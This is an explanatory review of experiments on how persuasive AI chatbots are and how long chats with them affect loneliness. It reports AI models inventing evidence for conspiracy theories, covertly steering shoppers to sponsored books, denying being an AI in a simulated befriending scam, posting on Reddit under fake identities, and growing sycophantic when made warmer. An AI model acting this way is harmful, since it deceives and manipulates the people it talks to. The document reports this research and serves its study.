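AI seems to be somewhat more persuasive to people who trust it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined three experiments on conspiracy beliefs and found that people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. Those with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points, though, so trust isn't essential. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found that the people AI influenced most were more trusting of it, more agreeable and more extraverted. Information could still have a strong effect, because a trusting person may accept more of the same facts.

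### False claims can persuade too

An AI that persuades by giving information is reassuring only if the information is true. In the levers study, fact-checking software rated 81% of the AI's claims as more accurate than not. But several changes that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For an AI with every advantage combined, an estimated 30% of claims were inaccurate.

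The false claims may be a side effect rather than the reason the AI is persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that produces 25 claims about a minor policy may run out of accurate ones.

In the contests between AI and humans, people didn't seem to notice when their partner made false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were false (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This is less encouraging than the quiz, where people could more easily catch Claude in an error and then grew wary of it.

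*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of truth and falsehood. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions, so its safeguards had little effect.

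People rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger, felt it gave them more new information and found it less adversarial. Its task was easier in one respect, because everyone had chosen a theory they already found somewhat plausible and it was agreeing with them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI can persuade a firm sceptic to believe a conspiracy theory. It also does little to test Mercier's view that people resist bad arguments for unwelcome conclusions.

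Truth did have some advantages. Sixteen percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After a second AI corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The percentage of people willing to post something supporting a theory fell by 24 points after the AI argued against it. That percentage rose by no more than 9 points with any model after the AI argued for a theory, and even that rise could be due to chance. These were practice posts that nobody published, so real sharing could be different.

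Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped. It then raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points, but lowered belief about as well as it did without the instruction. In some conversations, the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people with true but selective facts, which a fact-checker looking at one claim at a time would miss.

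In the last experiment, the researchers told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

The share of Claude's claims that were false was about half that of Grok's and Gemini's, yet Claude was at least as persuasive. This is further evidence that an AI can mislead people without lying constantly. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, so developers can evidently build a model that resists this kind of misuse. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these figures don't show how the newer ones behave.

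### Labels on messages and in conversations

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave people AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.7 points. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

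Earlier findings were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, includes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. How persuasive people judge an argument to be can differ from how much it changes their minds, which may explain part of the disagreement. Labels do seem to work on pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people were less likely to believe what an AI-generated image appeared to show if it was labeled. A photograph of a flood is no longer evidence once people know it is fake, but an argument for building a flood barrier is no better or worse because of who wrote it.

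The results for conversations also differ. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which AI lowered conspiracy beliefs about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. But the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a study of 554 people by Ballot and colleagues in which belief in COVID-19 conspiracies fell further when people thought their partner was human.

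In theory, warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them should work better than a label. *Just the Facts* gave some participants such a warning before the chat. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for those who weren't warned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its AI also told the truth, and a warning might help more against one that deceives people.

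### Not bothering to argue back

Labeling an AI as an AI might even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

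Tomaino's explanation is that people don't see much point in arguing with an AI because they think its position is fixed. Arguing back strengthens people's own view by making them think of more reasons for it, so people who don't argue with an AI miss out on this protection against persuasion. Similarly, people in the debates with GPT-4 often ended up more convinced of the side they had just defended.

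The experiments tested the explanation by changing how much reason people had to argue. When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage shrank. Giving people the goal of persuading their partner had the same effect. The advantage also shrank when people received a single message and couldn't reply, which fits Gallegos and colleagues' finding that labels on messages make no difference.

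Another explanation is that people see AI as a fairer source. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, who found that people were more open to messages opposing their views when they thought an AI had written them. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The messages were one-way, so a reluctance to argue back can't explain the result. But being open to a message is only a first step toward changing one's mind, so both explanations could be right.

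Neither can explain AI's lead over the debaters and canvassers, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people who their partner was, and slowing AI down removed its lead over the coached debaters. But AI's long, almost instant replies may also leave people less chance to argue back.

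## Experiments on votes, petitions, purchases and scams

Most of the experiments so far ended with a rating, which participants can change without consequence. The donation contest, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that Claude raised more than professional canvassers, did involve money, though only a few pence. Five other experiments also measured a choice or action. They differ in what was at stake, whether any human did the same job as the AI, and what participants knew about their conversation partner.

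| Setting | Human comparison | Stakes | What people knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | None | A real election, but only a stated preference | Their partner was an AI |
| Petitions | None | A real signature, with name and email address | Their partner was an AI, but not that it wanted to persuade them |
| Book shopping | None (a search engine instead) | An e-book or $1 | Their partner was an AI, but few noticed it was promoting certain books |
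| A week on WhatsApp | Trained university staff | Installing a harmless app | They thought both partners were human |
| Reddit debates | Ordinary commenters | Publicly conceding a point | They didn't know about the AI or the experiment |

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots campaign for real candidates. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, chatted for about six minutes with an AI that argued for one of the two, and then rated their preference again. The researchers chose the AI's candidate at random. They told participants that they were talking to an AI, and told the AI which candidate each participant preferred.

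The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, according to Waldron (2026) in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. This was roughly four times the effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump AI had less effect on likely Harris voters. Waldron reports 1.51 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

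The effects were much larger in Canada, where 1,530 people took part in the week before the April 2025 election, and in Poland, where 2,118 did so in the two weeks before the presidential election that May. In both countries the AI moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

As with the campaign ads, familiarity may explain part of the difference. Mark Carney had led Canada's Liberals for less than two months, and Karol Nawrocki, one of the two Polish candidates, had never held elected office. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a smaller test with 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also the easiest to persuade. But the experiments took place in different countries and at different points in a campaign, which could explain some of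 the difference too.

The AI's persuasiveness depended heavily on facts, as in the experiments on policy issues and conspiracy theories. When the researchers stopped it from using facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Its claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. The researchers checked this with fact-checking software they had tested against professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same result.

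When the researchers surveyed the Americans again more than a month later, the effects were weaker but still evident, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A shift in September could therefore have mostly faded by November. The Canadian and Polish chats took place close to election day, so their effects had less time to fade.

Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 people who had said they wouldn't vote for Harris said they would after talking to the pro-Harris AI. The figure for Trump was one in 35. It is harder to say how many votes changed, because these are survey answers and most voters would hear more about the election between a few minutes with a chatbot and voting.

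### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. In chats lasting about seven minutes, an AI tried to get each person to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, give their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

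The persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. The AI had less effect on donations. In the first experiment, people received a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the AI persuaded them to donate an average of 8p more of it.

The researchers also tested whether the AI versions that most increased support for a petition won the most signatures. In the first experiment, they combined five models with three kinds of instructions to make 15 versions. A version's effect on support for the petition was almost unrelated to its effect on signing (a correlation of 0.05). In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was also weak (0.18).

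Fifteen averages are too few to rule out a relationship. By a standard calculation, they are also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5. The correlation also compares versions of AI rather than individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than people who didn't.

The researchers assigned the AI's instructions at random, so comparing them gives stronger evidence. In earlier research, telling the AI to give facts about the issue had changed opinions most, and it did well again here. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but both led to about the same number of signatures. In the second, it ranked last of the eight strategies.

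| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Hackenburg and colleagues think this is because changing people's minds and getting them to act are different tasks. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but most of the signatures it won came from people who did. Someone who has disliked factory farming for years doesn't need more facts about it, and she may never have signed anything because nobody asked her when she had two minutes to spare. Facts could convince a neighbour who had never thought about the issue that the petition has a point, without making him care enough to give his email address.

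The experiments on claim density therefore show how AI changes what people say they think, but a campaign that copied their methods to get people to act might choose less effective ones. Dense information still raised petition signing by 16 points, though the alternatives raised it more.

The eight strategies may have done about equally well because they all had people spend seven minutes on the petition's cause before seeing the request to sign, while the control group chatted about topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Some of the effect may come just from that attention, and a person or a decent leaflet might have produced part of it. The experiment did not include a human persuader for comparison. The researchers reviewed other petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that their own effects were similar or larger, but those experiments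 varied widely.

They also think that the harder part for a campaign may be getting people to chat at all without paying them.

### Choosing a book

The AI in the petition experiments was told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, and a shop also has reason to hide this. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored".

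Afterwards, they asked people whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, toward which books. The detection score in the table is the average share of each person's guesses that were correct. People who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
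| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference on its own, so the instruction to persuade accounts for most of the effect. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any steering, and they were usually right about which books it was promoting.

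The chatbots praised the sponsored books and talked down the others, giving them flat descriptions or warnings and about 67 fewer words each. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot talked down the others more. Lavish praise made no clear difference, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book got it. These are correlations, since the experiment left the choice of tactics to the models. Shoppers missed the talking down, probably because a lukewarm description of one novel doesn't look like an advertisement for another.

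The chatbot that had to hide its intentions used less of this treatment and sold fewer sponsored books, but it still sold them about 1.8 times as often as the search page.

People shown the warning and labels chose sponsored books only 5.7 percentage points less often, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is a little weaker than one within a single experiment, because the researchers tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on newly recruited people. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the theory that people resist persuasion once they recognize it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's descriptions.

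To test whether people valued the book they had picked, the researchers offered them $1 instead of it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. Another reading is that most people didn't much care, since about two-thirds preferred the dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People are easy to steer when a choice matters so little to them, so the result may not carry over to buying a laptop or a pension.

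The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average, and the steered shoppers may have lost nothing. But a real shop would have reason to push whatever earned it the most. When people learned what the chatbot had been doing, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop was about 1 point among people who had used the search page.

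No human bookseller took part, so the experiment doesn't show that AI sells better than people. A good shop assistant with the same instructions might steer just as many customers, though not thousands of them at once. (The researchers found afterwards that they couldn't send out e-books and paid people the price instead, but nobody knew that while choosing.)

### A week of texting with a stranger

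The experiment closest to ordinary texting is about romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks and then talk them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending. Participants texted two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was an AI running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but participants thought both were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. The conversations stayed platonic.

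On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then filled in questionnaires on how much they trusted each partner and how connected they felt.

Participants trusted the AI more than the human partners (p = 0.007), with the clearest differences in emotional trust and connection. The AI also seemed more reliable, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. One described it as "almost addictive" company, and another said it was a very good listener. The AI got 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners.

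Those percentages come from only 22 people, so about ten said yes to the AI and four to the human. By a standard exact test, a gap that size would be statistically significant only if everyone who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and some people may have had more use for the tool. The evidence on trust is better, because each person rated both partners. But 10 of the 32 people who started the experiment dropped out, and most participants had ties to one university.

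The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and texted a stranger as a work assignment. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and would probably do better. The AI did better than a fairly willing stranger, much as in the experiments on closeness, but here the contact lasted a week and both sides could respond to each other.

During the week, some participants wondered whether the AI was human. One asked it whether it was using AI to write its replies and believed its denial. But when told that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret odd moments once they know an AI was involved. The task also amounts to a three-party Turing test with a week to prepare, and participants did far better than Jones and Bergen's judges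 did after five or 15 minutes. The AI was an older one, which may have made it easier to identify. Whatever the explanation, being able to identify the AI didn't protect participants who had no reason to look for one.

The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them trafficking victims. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT daily, for jobs such as translating messages and drafting replies. None described an operation that used AI to handle the whole relationship with a target. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

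Existing safeguards did little to stop an AI from playing this role. Three models instructed to pose as human denied being an AI every time the researchers asked. The researchers also tested three companies' content filters on 250 invented scam conversations. The filters flagged some of them, but only for harmless remarks, such as a joke about someone's awkwardness. One of the filters caught 98% of invented tax scams, which involve threats and demands for money, but a scam built on friendly conversation contains nothing for a filter to detect until the very end.

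### Undercover on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Unlike the people on WhatsApp, these users hadn't agreed to be in a study. Forum users award a "delta" to the writer of a reply that changes their view, even partly.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes comments on 1,061 posts. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best. Some replies drew on the user's age, ethnicity, politics and other traits, which an AI had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. Others came from a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

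| Who replied | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the user | 18% |
| AI without a profile | 17% |
| AI with training on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary human commenters | 3% |

The profiles made no clear difference, which matches the weak results for personal tailoring in controlled experiments. Training on successful comments didn't help either, although that version also used a different mix of models.

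The gap between AI and humans is large, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers randomly assigned posts among the three kinds of AI, not between AI and humans. Ordinary commenters write one reply, often in a hurry, while the AI sent the best of 16. The results cover only 478 posts, because the team left out more than half that were later deleted. A broader count by the news site The Decoder found 137 deltas from 1,783 AI comments, or about 8%. This rate is lower, presumably because it includes follow-up replies and deleted posts. A delta is also a polite public gesture on a forum for people who want to hear the other side, and nobody checked whether those who gave one still held the new view a week later.

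The false identities make the result even harder to interpret. Besides the rape victim and the trauma counselor, the accounts posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter and a gay Roman Catholic, among others, according to NBC Miami's *Researchers secretly infiltrated a popular Reddit forum with AI bots, causing outrage*. Readers may give more weight to an argument about race from someone who claims relevant personal experience, and most human commenters presumably didn't invent theirs. The experiment didn't vary the use of false identities, so it can't show how much of the AI's persuasiveness came from them rather than from its skill at arguing.

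According to the draft, no user voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. But Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team began with 34 accounts and that 21 were soon shadow-banned, which hides an account's posts from everyone else.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum itself, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people.

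The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but defended the experiment. They argued that studies of people who have agreed to take part, and so know that someone may be trying to persuade them, can't show what a malicious actor could do to people who suspect nothing. They also said they had read every comment before posting it and had told the models not to deceive anyone. One comment began "I say this as a Black Man", which is hard to reconcile with that instruction.

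Their first argument is better, because none of the other four experiments can show how AI persuasion affects people who haven't been recruited for a study. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified in research of high social value, but stressed that consent and involving communities in the planning are important. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators for permission first without warning individual users, though it would then have had to accept their answer.

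The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also said the risks were minimal and the findings were too important to suppress. After Reddit announced that it was sending formal legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish. They closed public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch had already saved a copy.

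## Trials in which people chat with AI for weeks

Most of the conversations described so far lasted minutes, and people rated them as soon as they ended. In a first chat with an AI, people feel a curiosity that later wears off, and they haven't yet noticed that it praises everything they say. A short chat in a laboratory also doesn't replace time with other people, but an hour with a chatbot every evening might replace calling a friend.

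Feeling less lonely after each chat with an AI may not make people less lonely in the long run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that people's loneliness fell about as much after a chat with an AI companion as after a chat with another person. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the improvement also appeared when people talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. But in a hypothetical case, a woman could rate her loneliness at 40 out of 100 before each chat and 33 after it, return to 40 by the next evening, and end the week as lonely as she began it. To find a lasting change, researchers have to measure loneliness before the first chat and again at the end of the trial, and compare the change with that in a control group.

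### Two weeks with a classmate or a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran a two-week trial with 296 students in their first semester, when many have just left their friends behind. They published the results in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. They randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day.

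The researchers wanted Sam to behave like a perfect roommate who always listens and never judges, Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* Sam used emojis and could return to a subject from three days before. It didn't pretend to be human. Fisher, in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging*, quotes its instructions, which described it as a "supportive AI friend", and adds that the researchers told it not to press students to reveal personal things.

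Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate and by about 2% among those who texted a chatbot named Sam, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. It also fell by about 2% among students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam relieved bad moods better than the journal did, an effect Li compares to that of a painkiller.

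The researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 days of conversation. Sam's messages scored higher than the students' on empathy and engagement, even though Sam did less to relieve loneliness. Outside readers in earlier studies had also judged AI replies more compassionate than human ones.

After the two weeks, the chat rooms stayed open for an optional third week, which directly tested whether students would come back by choice. Of the students with a human partner, 33% carried on, more than twice the share of those with Sam (14%), and 37% swapped contact details. Only 3% of those with a journal continued. The gap between human partners and Sam may slightly overstate students' preference for people, because either person can restart a conversation between two people, and ignoring a classmate is ruder than ignoring a chatbot.

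In the WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues, people preferred the AI, but they thought it was a person, and their human partners were texting as a work assignment. Li's students knew that Sam was an AI, and their human partners were new on campus and had their own reasons to want a friend. Because the experiments differ in both respects, we can't tell from them whether knowing that the partner was an AI mattered more than the quality of the human company.

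Li and colleagues think that people become less lonely partly by caring for someone else. Students showed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Li told UBC News that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". The team also suggests that a thoughtful message means more from a classmate who is busy with exams than from a chatbot that is always available. Unlike Sam, a classmate can also invite someone to a study session or to join a volleyball team.

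The trial can't separate these explanations. If the benefit came mostly from invitations, texting was mainly a way of meeting people, and a pen pal in another country might have helped no more than Sam. If it came mostly from giving support, the pen pal should have helped almost as much as the classmate.

The human pairs also had the advantage of meeting briefly in person before they started texting (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who don't live among thousands of potential friends.

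### Four weeks with warmer and colder AI

A friendly manner may be what attracts people to an AI at first. To test whether that attraction lasts, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly the AI was in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a trial with 2,028 adults in the UK. Each had a conversation of five to ten minutes with an AI every weekday for four weeks.

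The researchers used a steering vector to make five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that software adds to a model's internal calculations as it reads and writes. Adding the whole vector made the model joke, show emotion, talk about its "experiences" and try to build a relationship. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The other three versions had half the vector added, half subtracted, or none at all. Users can often override a persona prompt by asking the model to behave differently, but the steered models kept their manner when tested with such requests.

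The trial also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the warm versions (points) | Pattern over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (could be chance) | Little change in the lead |
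| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | 6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |

The warm versions lost most of their lead in engagement because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while the cold versions' ratings rose by 0.19. This narrowed the gap by 0.36 points per session, or about 7 points over the 19 sessions after the first. Heyselaar's example of a chatbot "friend" that people liked less with each conversation fits the decline in the warm versions' ratings.

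People found the AI most engaging, and became most attached to it, when the researchers added only half the vector. Kirk and colleagues compare people's negative reaction to the warmest version with the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. By their measure, a typical model released in 2025 was already about a third of the way up the warm side of the scale.

The results only partly fit social penetration theory, which predicts that people grow closer as they reveal more. People who discussed their emotional lives felt more comfortable sharing personal things than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. They also came to rely on the AI more. But participants overall felt less understood as the weeks went by. Giving the AI a memory made little difference to how much people liked it, although they clearly noticed that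 it remembered them.

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. A smoker may crave each cigarette but hardly enjoy it. In the trial, people enjoyed the warm AI less over time but felt sadder when the week's chats ended. They also reported about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship than people who had a cold version. After a single conversation, warmth made no clear difference to that interest a month later.

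The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the AI and a pleasant daily task that paid £12 an hour. Losing the task could explain why sadness rose in every group, but not why it rose faster with the warm versions. However, that difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

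The researchers measured behavior as well as self-reports by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate study where people had talked to the AI only once. But people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, and on average they were no more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions of the AI than to the cold ones.

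The team also found that 23% of people liked the AI less over the month but felt sadder to leave it, and called this a signal of dependency. However, sadness rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. If the two changes were unrelated, we would expect about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) to show both, which is more than the 23% observed.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm AI instead of a cold one, one more person shows this pattern. When the conversations are also emotional, the estimate is one in 11. Nobody asked these people to use the AI less, so we don't know whether they were dependent in the sense of finding it hard to cut down.

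Talking to a warm AI for a month didn't measurably improve people's lives compared with talking to a cold one. People were in a slightly better mood after talking to the warm AI, but this benefit faded over the weeks. Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was the same with both, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations. Loneliness and social connection didn't clearly differ either.

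People who discussed their feelings with the AI ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The feelings group did about as well as people who had talked to the AI only once, so the emotional chats may have had no effect. Discussing policy every day seems to have improved emotional health slightly.

Some of the AI's early appeal may have come from flattery as well as warmth. In the researchers' tests, steering the model toward relationships also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers point out that developers often train models on ratings of single conversations, where a warm AI has its biggest lead. Such ratings will overstate how much people like it a month later.

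### Why heavy users fare worse

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

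None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference to any of the four outcomes. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that some kinds of use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", as 404 Media quotes it. The current version no longer reports this benefit.

People who used the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. The trial can't show whether heavy use harmed them, because people were randomly assigned a kind of chatbot but chose how long to spend with it.

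A participant might break up with his girlfriend in the second week, lose touch with the friends they shared, and start talking to the chatbot for an hour every night. At the end of the month, he would be using it heavily and feeling very lonely, but the chatbot would have caused neither the breakup nor the loneliness. It may even have made the month easier. The researchers can't correct for this by adjusting for how lonely he was at the start, because the breakup came later.

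Loneliness can also lead to heavy use without any such crisis. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months and found that more chatbot use predicted more loneliness on one measure, while feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use on another. The link between time spent and problematic use is even harder to interpret, because questionnaires about problematic use partly measure loss of control over use, so heavy users will tend to score higher almost by definition.

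Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more attractive as company, were more dependent on it. Those feelings might lead to dependence or result from it.

Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so comparing the assigned conditions can't show whether people would have been better off without one. With about 330 people in each voice or text group, a standard calculation suggests that the trial could reliably detect differences of around 0.2 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. It would probably have missed a difference as small as the one between emotional and policy conversations in the UK trial.

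### Assigning people to use AI more, or less

To test whether using AI affects loneliness, the economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran a trial in France in early 2026, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

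People who received the instruction became slightly lonelier and more depressed than the others, and slightly less satisfied with their lives. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated their conversations with AI as pleasant, on average more so than the control group did. The gap between momentary enjoyment and lasting benefit was widest here.

Any effect is probably slight. According to Fréget, Reshef and Senik's analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), even 8,000 completed surveys would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations. One of the trial's loneliness scales adds up three questions, for a total between 3 and 9. If the standard deviation were 2 points, that effect would be 0.12 points, as if one person in eight gave an answer one step lonelier on one question. The trial could therefore find a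 statistically clear effect that is too small for most people to notice.

However, the comparison includes everyone who received the instruction, even those who ignored it. The effect on people who did talk to an AI every day could be larger. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants to report how often they complied.

The economists had set out opposing predictions in advance. Talking to an AI might help people work through their problems or keep them dwelling on them, and it might give them the confidence to see others or replace seeing others. The results fit the more pessimistic prediction in each case. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance, leaving a person less inclined to call someone or go out for dinner.

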